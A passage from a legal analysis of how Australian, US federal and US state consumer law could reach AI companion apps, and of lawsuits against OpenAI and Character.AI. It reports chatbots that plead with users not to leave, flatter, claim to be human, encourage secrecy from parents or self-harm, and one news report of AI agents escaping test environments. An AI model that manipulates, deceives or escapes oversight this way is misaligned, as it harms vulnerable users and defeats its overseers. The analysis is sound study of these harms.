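An Australian court does not have to find a transactional decision. It could consider the widower's lost evenings, his distress and the way the firm runs the service after he has paid. The Parliamentary Library's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill 2026* (2026) cites *Lux* as an example of courts taking distress and embarrassment into account. If an app made its character cold and cruel to users who talked about their human friends, that might not lead anyone to buy or cancel anything. British law could struggle to deal with such conduct, but an Australian court could still find it unconscionable.

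The Australian test requires more proof of wrongdoing. A British authority can win by showing that a practice fell below a professional standard and was likely to change what an average grieving customer bought. It need not show that anyone acted shamefully. An Australian court considers all the circumstances, including those that favour the firm. In *ASIC v Kobelt*, which the High Court decided under a matching ban in financial services law, these included the customers' willing use of the storekeeper's credit.

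The memory charge is therefore easier to challenge under British law, because he had to decide whether to pay more. The pleading is easier to challenge under Australian law, if the ACCC can prove what the firm knew.

### Australia's new ban on manipulation

The ACCC had argued for years that some harmful practices, particularly online, were neither misleading nor bad enough to be unconscionable. The Australian Parliament responded by passing a general ban on unfair trading practices on 2 July 2026. The ban will apply from 1 July 2027 (Australian Treasury, *Unfair trading tricks and traps to be banned*, 2026), so no court has interpreted it yet.

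According to the Parliamentary Library's summary of the bill as introduced, the new section 28B has two elements. The conduct must manipulate the consumer, or unreasonably distort the environment in which the consumer makes a decision. It must also cause, or be likely to cause, detriment, "whether financial or otherwise". LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, describes the enacted ban in much the same terms.

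The Australian government's explanatory memorandum defines manipulation as wrongful interference that changes a consumer's behaviour, decisions or actions against the consumer's interests, even if the firm was not dishonest. It also lists wasted time, frustration and diminished choice as possible detriments. This wording suits the pleading better than any EU or British test, and the ACCC could use the farewell experiments as evidence of wasted time.

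The ban also applies without anyone having to decide who is vulnerable. The woman who joined the app in good health gets most of her protection under European law only after she has become dependent. Under section 28B, the ACCC could act against the app's pleading from her first evening if it manipulated her and wasted her time.

The Australian Industry Group wanted the law to cover only material financial detriment, and warned that courts might condemn ordinary marketing after the fact. The Australian Finance Industry Association proposed excluding trivial inconvenience. Their concern is reasonable, given that the needy plea in the experiments took up an average of 26 seconds of strangers' time. Without a threshold, that might technically be enough to count as detriment, although the ACCC would be wiser to bring a case about users who lose hours.

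A companion firm would have two main defences. The memorandum excludes "legitimate, reasonable or generally accepted" marketing and sales practices, and the firm could point out that five of the six companion apps in the farewell audit used manipulative replies. A court could answer that a tactic can be common without users having accepted it. The firm might also argue that the ban applies only to sales. Consumer groups complained that the draft focused on the sales process and neglected problems after purchase, and the memorandum explains distortion in terms of economic decisions, such as seeking a refund. But the memorandum doesn't limit manipulation in that way, so the ACCC should base its case on manipulation rather than distortion.

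| Design in the example | Britain: DMCC Act | Australia: unconscionable conduct | Australia: section 28B, from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory moved to a dearer plan | Strong | Arguable, if the firm knew it was exploiting grief | Arguable, since an open price change may be legitimate |
| Pleading at log-off | Arguable, mainly as a breach of professional diligence | Arguable, with proof of what the firm knew | Strong |
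| "I miss you" notifications | Arguable, and stronger if he has asked for them to stop | Weak on their own | Arguable |
| Constant warmth | Weak | Weak | Weak, unless the firm uses it to manipulate |

The penalties could be large. Parliament has separately doubled the maximum for breaches of competition law and parts of the consumer law to A$100 million per offence, according to Mondaq's *Significant changes for Australian competition and consumer laws*. The Law Council's competition and consumer committee questioned whether Australia needed the new ban, since existing law might already cover the practices that worried the government. That objection is fair for hidden fees, which the ACCC had already punished under older rules. It is less convincing for an AI companion that wastes a user's evenings without misleading him, because without the ban the ACCC would have to persuade a court that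 the firm's conduct was unconscionable.

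## Can US federal law on unfair and deceptive practices reach them?

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Its test for unfairness is mainly about money and physical safety and gives little weight to feelings, whereas Australia's new ban counts wasted time as harm. Deception requires something misleading but no separate proof of injury. Only the FTC can enforce section 5, so the widower could complain to the agency but could not sue the firm under it.

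### The unfairness test

Subsection (n) of *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 45*, which codifies section 5 of the FTC Act, lets the FTC call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers. Consumers must also be unable to reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. The FTC may consider established public policy as evidence, but may not make it the main basis for finding a practice unfair.

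In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC stopped treating immoral or unscrupulous conduct as a separate ground for finding a practice unfair, because it had never relied on that ground alone. If a firm tested its AI product's pleading with users and then kept it, the FTC would therefore treat the tests mainly as evidence of how the pleading affects people, whereas an Australian court would pay close attention to the firm's decision to keep it.

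#### Substantial injury

In its 1980 statement, the FTC described monetary harm as the usual kind of injury and also counted unwarranted risks to health and safety. It said that emotional impact "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair". In a footnote, it added that it might consider emotional effects in an extreme case where tangible injury could be clearly demonstrated. It compared this with the law that stops debt collectors from making harassing late-night calls.

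At least one court has gone further. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2007), a federal judge in Wyoming counted emotional harm to people whose phone records a company had obtained and sold without their consent. An appeals court upheld the decision. But those people had never dealt with the company, whereas the widower chose his app and enjoys at least some of it.

Someone who lost a job or needed medical treatment because of their dependence on a companion would have a tangible injury, but the widower has mostly lost time. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), an appeals court counted as injury the time and trouble it took people to recover money taken through fraudulent cheques. Those people were undoing a wrong, though, while an evening of conversation is part of what the widower pays for. The FTC would have to isolate the extra time he spends after trying to leave. Under the 1980 statement, a small harm to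 many people can count as substantial, but a judge might still call the 26 seconds measured in the farewell experiments trivial.

The charge for memory is easier to challenge, because it costs the user money. The FTC could also argue that heavy use creates a health risk, since the statute covers likely injury as well as actual injury. The published trials would provide little support for that argument, because they covered only light use.

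#### Reasonable avoidance

The firm's obvious defence is that the user can close the app, but that does not settle whether he could reasonably have avoided the injury. The FTC generally expects consumers to protect themselves by comparing products and leaving bad ones, but it intervenes when a seller "unreasonably creates or takes advantage of an obstacle" to a free decision. It also recognises that consumers could avoid almost any injury in theory, for instance by hiring experts to test everything they buy.

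Two old cases cited in the 1980 statement resemble the widower's. Salesmen at an Arthur Murray dance studio worked in teams, applied emotional pressure and refused to let customers leave the room until they signed a contract. Holland Furnace's servicemen took customers' furnaces apart and would not reassemble them until the customers agreed to buy parts or services. The pleading in the widower's case also applies emotional pressure, but it does not physically confine him, which is a large difference. The memory charge is closer to the furnace case, because the firm withholds something he already relies on until he pays.

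The law is unsettled on whether dependence itself makes harm unavoidable. The FTC raised a similar question in 1997, when it alleged that the Joe Camel cigarette campaign was unfair because it encouraged minors to smoke and exposed them to addiction. It dropped the case in 1999, after a settlement between the states and the tobacco companies had banned cartoon characters in cigarette advertising. No court ruled on the argument, which concerned minors and a physically addictive drug.

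The woman who joined the app in good health and later failed twice to cancel has better evidence on this point than the widower, because nobody has shown that he tried to cut down and could not. His best argument is about the memory charge. When he began talking about his wife, he had no reason to expect that the firm would later charge more for remembering her. By the time he found out, he could avoid the charge only by losing what he had built up.

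#### Comfort against harm

The FTC counts an injury only if the practice does net harm, and it includes the cost of any remedy in that calculation. The result depends on which practice the FTC challenges. If it challenged the AI companion as a whole, the firm could point to the relief from loneliness that users report, and would probably win.

If the FTC challenged only the product's pleading with users not to leave, the firm could point to few benefits, because enjoyment was not what kept people talking in the farewell experiments. Removing the pleading would reduce engagement somewhat but leave the comfort users get intact. The case over the memory charge is more balanced, because a more expensive plan may pay for storage and keep the basic plan cheap. The FTC accepts that a practice can disadvantage buyers in one way while lowering the price they pay. Constant warmth is again the hardest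 design to challenge, because the comfort and any harm come from the same behaviour.

### Deception by a character that admits it is an AI

The FTC (1983) considers a representation, omission or practice deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. It is material if it is likely to affect consumers' choices or conduct regarding a product.

The reference to conduct helps the widower because the FTC could rely on how a false impression affects his use of the app, without having to show a transactional decision. It also would not have to prove substantial injury, because it regards injury and materiality as "different names for the same concept".

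It is hard to show that the product misleads the user. The character tells him that it misses him, but he knows it is software, and the FTC generally ignores exaggerations that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. Disclosure is not always a complete defence, since the FTC accepts that a pro forma disclaimer may fail to correct a false message, but a firm that is open about the AI from the start has done more than that.

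A case is much simpler when the chatbot claims to be human. *Letter to FTC re AI Chatbots*, by US senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026), describes Mr Wongbandue, who had retired early after a stroke reduced his ability to focus. An AI companion repeatedly assured him that it was a real person and gave him a fake address where they could meet. Those claims were false and plainly affected what he did.

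In the widower's case, the FTC could argue, as an EU authority could, that the firm concealed the reason for the plea. The FTC has found deception where sales representatives misrepresented why they were contacting a customer. If it could show that the firm intended the plea to pass for affection, it could infer that this impression was material. It would still have to persuade a court that a reasonable user takes a character's plea as a statement about the company's motives. It would also face the same objection as an EU authority, that the widower might stay even if he knew the reason.

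As in the EU, the memory charge is deceptive only if the firm already planned it when he signed up and didn't tell him. Materiality would then be easy to show, because the 1983 statement treats cost as material.

His grief may also change the standard the FTC applies. The 1983 statement mostly discusses groups that a firm targets, but its summary also covers a practice that "affects" a particular group. The FTC might therefore be able to judge the app by its effect on reasonable bereaved users, even though the firm advertises to everyone.

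| Design in the example | Unfairness | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Memory moved to a dearer plan | Arguable | Strong if the firm hid its plan to charge, otherwise weak |
| Pleading at log-off | Weak without proof of tangible harm | Arguable, because the app conceals the motive |
| "I miss you" notifications | Weak | Arguable for the same reason |
| Constant warmth | Weak | Weak, unless the firm advertises benefits it cannot support |

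### The children's advertising fight

The FTC's caution about unfairness goes back to a failed attempt to protect another vulnerable group. In 1978 the agency proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods to children. Its staff also suggested banning all television advertising aimed at children too young to understand that its purpose was to sell. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recounts that the Washington Post's editorial board wrote that the plan would turn the agency into "a great national nanny".

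Congress agreed with the critics and let the FTC's funding lapse briefly in 1980. In May of that year, it barred the agency from using unfairness as the basis for any rule in the children's advertising proceeding or a substantially similar one. The bar is still in force in subsection (h) of section 57a (*Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 57*). The FTC ended the proceeding in 1981. Its staff still thought very young children could not evaluate advertising, but had found no workable way to remove it from programmes that older people also watched.

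The FTC issued its unfairness statement in December 1980 to reassure Congress, which wrote the same basic test into law in 1994. In a speech, the FTC (2003) said it had misused its authority in the 1970s by using unfairness to legislate against perceived violations of public policy. It said it had then overcorrected, and in the 1990s had treated unfairness as a "theory of last resort".

Congress's bar covers only rules about advertising to children, so it would not stop the FTC from making a rule against characters that plead with adults. A rule against companions promoting paid upgrades to children would be riskier, because a company could argue that it is substantially similar to the 1978 proposal.

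Any such rule would take a long time. The FTC must first publish an advance notice and send it to House and Senate committees. It must then publish the proposed text, hold hearings at which interested parties may be able to cross-examine witnesses, and explain the rule's economic effects. It also needs reason to believe that the practice is widespread, and the audit of six companion apps would be useful evidence of that. Even a popular rule can fail on procedure. In July 2025 an appeals court struck down the FTC's rule on making subscriptions easier to cancel, because the agency had skipped a required economic analysis.

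### Cases on exploitative design

Without a rule, the FTC has to proceed case by case. It has won large sums over manipulative design, mostly in cases where companies used it to charge people without proper consent.

The Federal Trade Commission's cases about children's in-app purchases began with Apple, which agreed in January 2014 to refund at least $32.5 million. After a parent entered a password once, a child could buy virtual goods for 15 minutes without further approval. Google agreed to refund at least $19 million later that year. Amazon fought its case, but a federal judge ruled in 2016 that its billing was unfair. The company later agreed to a refund process covering more than $70 million in charges.

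Commissioner Joshua Wright dissented in the Apple case, arguing that the FTC should have weighed the harm to a small share of parents against the design's convenience for everyone else. An AI companion firm would make a similar argument about the many users who enjoy its character and never become dependent.

#### Epic Games

The Epic Games settlements of December 2022 came to $520 million. Epic, the maker of Fortnite, paid $275 million as a civil penalty for collecting children's data without parental consent, and $245 million for refunds. The refund case rested on several theories:

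- Epic's confusing button layout led players to buy items by accident, sometimes with a single press.
- Until 2018, children could buy in-game currency without the cardholder's consent.
- Epic locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges, which cut them off from everything they had already bought.

The locked accounts are the closest parallel to the widower's memory charge, because both firms use what a customer has built up on their service as leverage. But Epic's customers were disputing charges they had not authorised, while the firm in the widower's case openly asks him to pay a higher price.

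Fortnite turned on voice and text chat by default and matched children and teenagers with strangers. In the privacy case, the FTC made the more unusual claim that this was unfair because it exposed them to bullying, threats and traumatic subjects such as suicide. The FTC was therefore prepared to treat largely psychological harm from a default setting as substantial injury, at least for minors. Epic settled, so no court tested the claim.

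#### False affection and difficult exits

The FTC has also acted against firms that sold subscriptions by sending users fake messages that seemed to come from people interested in them. In 2014 the dating company JDI Dating agreed to pay $616,165 over fake profiles that sent flirtatious messages to new users, who had to upgrade before they could reply. In 2024 the makers of NGL, an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers, agreed to pay $5 million. The FTC and Los Angeles prosecutors alleged, among other things, that the app sent users fake messages that seemed to come from people they knew, then charged them for hints about the sender.

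In both cases, a firm used software to simulate interest in someone and charged for the next step, which is close to what a companion app does. The firms deceived users by making them think a person was there. The companion app's firm avoids the claim that succeeded against these companies by telling the widower that his character is an AI.

A company whose companion pleaded with users as they tried to cancel would face more legal risk. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, over allegations that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. That case relied partly on a separate statute, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires sellers to provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. The widower's character pleads only when he logs off, so that statute does not help him.

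#### What the FTC could recover

Violations involving children's data can bring large penalties because that data has its own statute and rule. According to Law360's *TikTok Inks $400M Deal With DOJ To End Kids' Privacy Suit*, TikTok agreed to pay $400 million to settle federal claims that it had illegally collected information from children under 13. Section 5 is weaker because it generally lets the FTC seek civil penalties only from a firm that has broken an existing order or knowingly broken a rule, not for a first unfair or deceptive practice.

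Refunds have also become harder to obtain. In *AMG Capital Management* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the FTC's usual method of getting them directly from a federal court. A slower route remains, but if the conduct broke no rule, the FTC must show that a reasonable person would have known it was dishonest or fraudulent. A first case against the widower's firm would therefore probably produce an order to stop and any refunds the firm agreed to pay.

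### Inquiries into chatbots

In January 2025 the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project asked the FTC to investigate Replika. They alleged that it used deceptive marketing to attract vulnerable people and designed its companions to encourage emotional dependence. The marketing allegations, which included misrepresented research and fake testimonials, fit ordinary deception law well. But to act on the allegation about dependence, the FTC would need to adopt a theory that no court has accepted. The FTC has not announced any action.

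In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their chatbots. It acted under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which authorises studies with no specific law enforcement purpose. The orders covered how the companies make money from engagement, approve characters, and test for negative effects before and after release. The answers could reveal the sort of internal test central to the widower's case.

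But the study concentrates on children and teenagers, and the companies behind five of the six apps in the farewell audit, including Replika, did not receive orders. The exception was Character.AI's owner, which has since entered bankruptcy. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a filing by 40 attorneys general seeking safeguards for users' private conversations in any sale.

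The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) in June 2026 that he expected to publish the chatbot report "sometime next year", though he said such studies usually take about five years. He wanted to understand the market before bringing enforcement actions, and said the agency would rely on established law against deception, unfairness and false advertising. The companies' answers would help the agency learn what consumers expect and judge whether their claims to consumers were false. As of early December 2026, the FTC appears to have published no report from the study and brought no case over a chatbot's emotional design.

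Ferguson's approach suits a companion marketed with unproven claims about mental health benefits. It is less suited to the widower's firm, which has made no false claim. In the meantime, states and families have tried to fill the gap this approach leaves by filing their own lawsuits.

An FTC proposal from July 2026 might unexpectedly help bring emotionally engaging AI products under deception law. The agency asked for comments on a policy statement about AI systems that answer questions, which PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) presents as a response to alleged political bias. As Techdirt explains the proposal, developers would probably be deceiving customers if, without disclosing it, they steered a model towards objectives that users did not expect. Longer sessions are arguably such an objective, so a lawyer could adapt the theory to a character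 that a firm instructs, or knowingly allows, to keep people talking.

The proposal concerns accuracy, so it would be hard to apply to the widower's companion, which he does not use to look up facts. A firm could also comply by clearly disclosing the objective, which might not reduce the pleading's effect on him. Techdirt's article opposing the proposal calls the theory novel and argues that it would interfere with protected speech.

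A separate FTC investigation has attracted more attention but has little to do with companionship. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported on 30 September that the agency had opened it that summer. It linked the investigation to concerns about AI safety, including incidents in which Anthropic's and OpenAI's AI agents had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency then subpoenaed both firms.

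The FTC's probe of OpenAI and Anthropic rests on the same ban on unfair or deceptive practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), a summary of the first press reports. The FTC had not said exactly which conduct it was examining, so emotional design could come up. But of the two companies, only OpenAI also received an order in the chatbot study, and nothing reported so far suggests that the agency has merged the inquiries.

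## What have states and families achieved in court against chatbot companies?

At least 11 states have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, and Kentucky has sued the company behind Character.AI. Families began suing before the states did, and some have reached settlements. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have held that a chatbot company broke consumer law by exploiting a user's attachment.

### How state law differs from federal law

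Every state has a statute against deceptive trade practices, and most also ban unfair ones. Many of these statutes follow section 5 of the FTC Act, and Florida's requires courts to give great weight to the FTC's interpretations. But state law can cover conduct that federal law does not.

Some states still use a test of unfairness that the FTC has abandoned. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI relies on the state Supreme Court's definition, under which a practice is unfair if it conflicts with settled public policy and is either "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous" or seriously harmful to consumers. Under this definition, a court could count it against the widower's firm that it tested the chatbot's pleading and kept it, but the court would still have to find that the pleading offends an established public policy. A Florida appeals court later used the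 FTC's current three-part test, so Florida argues that OpenAI fails both tests.

Several states also ban unconscionable practices, but they define them differently. Florida's complaint relies on a definition from contract law, which requires both a lack of meaningful choice and terms that unreasonably favour the other side. The memory charge might qualify, because the more expensive plan is a contract term and the widower has little real choice about it, but the chatbot's pleading is not a contract term. Texas lets consumers sue over conduct that takes advantage of their lack of "knowledge, ability, experience, or capacity" to a grossly unfair degree, and New Mexico's statute has nearly the same wording. A lawyer could argue that grief reduces a person's capacity to resist pleading or refuse a charge.

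Penalties can be higher when victims are older or disabled. Florida's usual maximum is $10,000 for each wilful violation, but it rises to $15,000 if the victim is disabled or aged 60 or over. California adds up to $2,500 per violation for victims who are disabled or at least 65. These rules affect the size of the penalty, not whether the firm broke the law. Because they depend on age and disability, harm to a healthy 50-year-old would not raise the penalty even if his wife had just died.

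Unlike section 5, most states' consumer protection laws let consumers sue for themselves. In Florida they can recover actual damages, usually the difference in value between what the firm promised and what it delivered, but the statute excludes claims for personal injury or death. The widower might recover part of his upgrade fee there. In Texas he could also claim for mental anguish if the firm acted knowingly.

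| Design in the example | Unfairness, older test | Unconscionability, as worded in Texas and New Mexico | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory moved to a dearer plan | Arguable | Arguable, and stronger soon after the death | Strong if the firm hid its plan to charge, otherwise weak |
| Pleading at log-off | Arguable, given the firm's tests | Arguable, if grief reduced his capacity to resist | Arguable, because the app conceals the motive |
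| "I miss you" notifications | Weak | Weak | Arguable for the same reason |
| Constant warmth | Weak | Weak | Weak |

### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Four of its ten claims are under the state's consumer statute, and the others include negligence, defective design and public nuisance, which means harm to a right that the public shares. Much of the complaint concerns violence, false information and children's data. But Florida also attacks several designs that could make people dependent:

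- Agreement and flattery: ChatGPT is reluctant to contradict users, which draws them into longer conversations.
- Imitated emotion: it uses "I" and emotional language, and presents itself as a friend.
- Memory: a feature that is on by default uses past conversations to simulate a personal connection.
- Prompts to continue: replies suggest further topics, which prolongs use.

Florida alleges that these designs bring OpenAI more training data and paid subscriptions. Its best example is Allan Brooks, a Canadian whom ChatGPT convinced that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. Florida alleges that ChatGPT told him he would need a paid plan to develop his theory, and that he upgraded immediately. A former OpenAI safety researcher who examined the conversations found that ChatGPT had flattered him in 91% of the exchanges. If the account is accurate, it connects flattery to a purchase, which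 the farewell experiments did not test. However, it describes only one man's experience, and he is not a Florida consumer.

Florida's evidence that teenagers become addicted to ChatGPT is weaker than the state suggests in its complaint. Florida cites a study of Reddit posts in which teenagers chose to write about their own overuse of companion chatbots. It says the MIT and OpenAI trial corroborates this study, but that trial enrolled adults. The trial also found a link between time spent and loneliness without establishing which caused the other.

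Florida's complaint covers adults more fully in some claims than in others. In its unfairness claim, Florida objects to features that promote compulsive use "including by children", so adults are covered too, but in its unconscionability claim it mentions compulsive use only by children. In its deception claim, Florida also alleges that ChatGPT falsely presents itself as having human characteristics, partly by using first-person pronouns. That theory could apply to almost any chatbot, and a judge may doubt that the word "I" misleads a reasonable adult who knows that ChatGPT is software.

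Florida is asking the court for civil penalties, damages and a permanent order against the practices it describes. The specific orders it requests would require OpenAI to get parental consent before collecting data from children under 13, and stop it from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them. None specifically addresses flattery, memory or emotional language. Even if Florida won everything it asked for, adults could be left with much the same chatbot plus a warning, unless the judge wrote a more detailed order.

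In a statement quoted in WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*, OpenAI replied that it had built safeguards for minors into its products, including a more protective version, an age-prediction tool and parental controls. The company puts users in the protective version if it is not confident of their age. Florida considers the safeguards inadequate, and the outcome of the dispute will depend largely on evidence about children.

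So far, courts have ruled only on where Florida's suit against OpenAI should be heard. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that Florida's references to the federal children's privacy law raised a federal question (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). In September, the judge sent it back to state court, finding no federal jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on a violation of federal law (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). The ruling is somewhat encouraging for other states because it lets them rely on federal standards and still keep their cases in their own courts.

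Later that month, Florida asked for an emergency order that would bar OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The attorney general argued that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT*). No ruling appears to have been published. The order would do little for adults who depend on the current version of ChatGPT.

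### The suits that followed

On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, describes the suits as separate but coordinated. All eight allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while it rushed safety testing. The Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* also presents that state's case as one about deception over safety.

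Some of the allegations concern emotional design. According to WDBO's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), Iowa alleges that ChatGPT pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. The states accuse OpenAI of deceiving adults as well as hurting children. Their complaints also extend beyond companionship, as Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports.

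The eight states want stronger safeguards, according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI answered that ChatGPT already has protections for teenagers and reminds users to take breaks during long sessions. It said teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information or productivity. That average doesn't show that the protections are adequate, because OpenAI's own research found signs of dependence concentrated among a small group of users. The company also said it wanted policies for the whole industry and "not just one company". This is a reasonable objection to regulating by lawsuit, since an order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors.

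Texas sued OpenAI and Altman the same month under its consumer protection laws. It alleges that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that in November California accused the company of making deceptive safety claims and creating a public nuisance. OpenAI therefore faces suits from a Republican-led state and a Democratic-led one.

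The states have good reasons to concentrate on deception, because they can compare a company's public promise of safety with what it knew and do not have to show that a warm manner harms people. But a company can easily comply by dropping the promise and keeping the design. The theory is also of little use against the widower's firm, which has not claimed that its app is safe.

Kentucky had already sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in January 2026. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* also names the company's two founders. According to State AG Report's *Kentucky AG Moves to Shut Down Unsafe AI Chats*, the state alleges that the company exposed children to sexual content, violence, substance abuse and self-harm, failed to check ages effectively, misled parents and unlawfully collected children's data. Kentucky's statute defines "unfair" as "unconscionable",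 so the state must meet a demanding standard wherever it cannot prove deception.

Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* argues that other states can adapt Kentucky's theories to their own laws. The theories transfer easily between states but are harder to apply to adults than to children, because age checks and parental consent are irrelevant to a 60-year-old subscriber.

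| Suit | Designs or conduct attacked | Main consumer theory | Are adults covered? | Remedy sought | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida v. OpenAI | Flattery, imitated emotion, memory, compulsive use | Unfairness, unconscionability and deception | Yes, but the specific orders mostly protect children | Injunction, penalties and damages | In state court, with no ruling on the merits |
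| Eight states v. OpenAI | Imitated compassion, requests for disclosure, dangerous advice | Mainly deception about safety | Yes, mainly as people whom OpenAI deceived | Stronger safeguards | Recently filed |
| Kentucky v. Character Technologies | Harmful content, weak age checks, data collection | Deception and unfairness | Hardly, since the focus is on children and parents | Injunction, penalties and surrender of profits | No reported judgment, and the company is bankrupt |

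### The families' lawsuits

Several states began investigating Character.AI because of a lawsuit by Megan Garcia. She alleged that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, became attached to a Character.AI chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, withdrew from the rest of his life, and paid for a subscription with his snack money. The chatbot exchanged romantic and sexual messages with him, and shortly before his death in February 2024 it asked him to "come home" to it.

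Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology. She argued that the app was defectively designed, that the company had failed to warn users, and that it had broken Florida's consumer protection law. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. The judge accepted that the app could be a product in claims about its design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

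This is the most useful ruling the families have obtained, but it did not establish that the character caused Sewell's death or that its affection was a defect. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would support a claim.

Other families sued in Texas, Colorado and New York. In one Texas case, parents alleged that after their autistic 17-year-old son complained about limits on his screen time, a character expressed sympathy with children who kill their parents. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others without disclosing the terms. The families avoided the risk of a trial, but because no evidence was heard in public, regulators and other users learned nothing about what the company knew.

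Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, a change it announced in October 2025 after a year of lawsuits and public pressure. The lawsuits probably contributed, although new laws were also on the way. The restriction was a far bigger change than better age checks, but it did nothing for adults.

The suits against OpenAI include more adults, but the first to attract wide attention was brought by the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. They sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death, discouraged him from leaving a sign that his family might notice, and offered itself as the first place where someone would really see him. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times.

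In November 2025 lawyers filed seven more cases on behalf of six adults and one teenager. Four of the users had died by suicide, and the others, including Brooks, said that ChatGPT had caused delusions or a mental health crisis. According to WNYC's report on Florida's suit, more than 20 cases had been filed against OpenAI over alleged harms. Together these cases make it hard to argue that only children are at risk, but they concern the most extreme outcomes. None of the cases described here is about an adult whose only complaint was that he spent too many evenings with a chatbot or paid more to keep it affectionate.

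Most of these are injury claims based on product liability or negligence, and the families may have to prove that ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI denies that it is one in suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where the gunman had consulted ChatGPT. It also argues that chatbots are not liable for criminals' use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Arguing that a chatbot is not a product would not help the widower's firm against a consumer claim, because consumer statutes also cover services.

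### Who gets the conversations when a company fails?

Character Technologies, which is in bankruptcy, holds private conversations about the mental health, relationships and emotional struggles of both adults and children, and a buyer might want them. On 14 October 2026, 40 attorneys general filed a notice seeking safeguards in any sale.

The states are concerned partly about the conversations and partly about the chatbot. The Illinois Attorney General notes that the company restricted minors' access voluntarily, so a buyer could reverse the restrictions. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) adds that characters posed as licensed professionals, encouraged children to use illegal drugs and told them to hide content from their parents. These findings come from the states' own investigation, and no court has tested them.

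US bankruptcy law gives users some protection if a company's privacy policy forbids it to pass on their personal information. The court generally cannot approve a sale of that information until it has appointed an independent privacy ombudsman and held a hearing. Users have much less protection if the policy already allows transfers to a buyer. In 2025 more than two dozen states went to court over the sale of customers' genetic data by the bankrupt testing company 23andMe. The judge approved a sale to a non-profit that was controlled by the company's co-founder and had promised to honour the existing privacy policy.

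The attorneys general have reserved the right to oppose a sale of Character.AI, but their notice alone does not stop one. A state can usually keep enforcing its consumer law against a bankrupt company, but it has to join the other creditors to collect any money, so if Kentucky won, an order that bound the buyer would probably be worth more than a large fine.

If the app's maker went bankrupt, a stranger might acquire everything the widower had said about his wife, or nobody might buy the app and the character would disappear. Privacy conditions address only the first risk. Strict conditions could make the second more likely if the conversations were what made the company worth buying.

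### The cases against Meta

The states' largest success over addictive design came against a social media company. In August 2026 Meta settled claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to keep young people using them and had misled the public about the dangers. The settlement ended a trial and involved 48 states. Meta agreed to changes including a default two-hour daily limit for minors. AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) puts the potential cost at about $18 billion, including a separate agreement with Texas.

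The time limit is a more interesting precedent for chatbots than the money, though the money matters too. It shows that state consumer law can limit how long people use a service, even though no state statute mentions screen time. A similar settlement with a companion chatbot company could limit session lengths, ban the chatbot from pleading with users to stay when they log off, or turn off notifications by default. The effect of a default depends on who can change it and how easily. If a lonely user could remove a limit with one tap, it would probably be least effective when he was most eager to keep talking.

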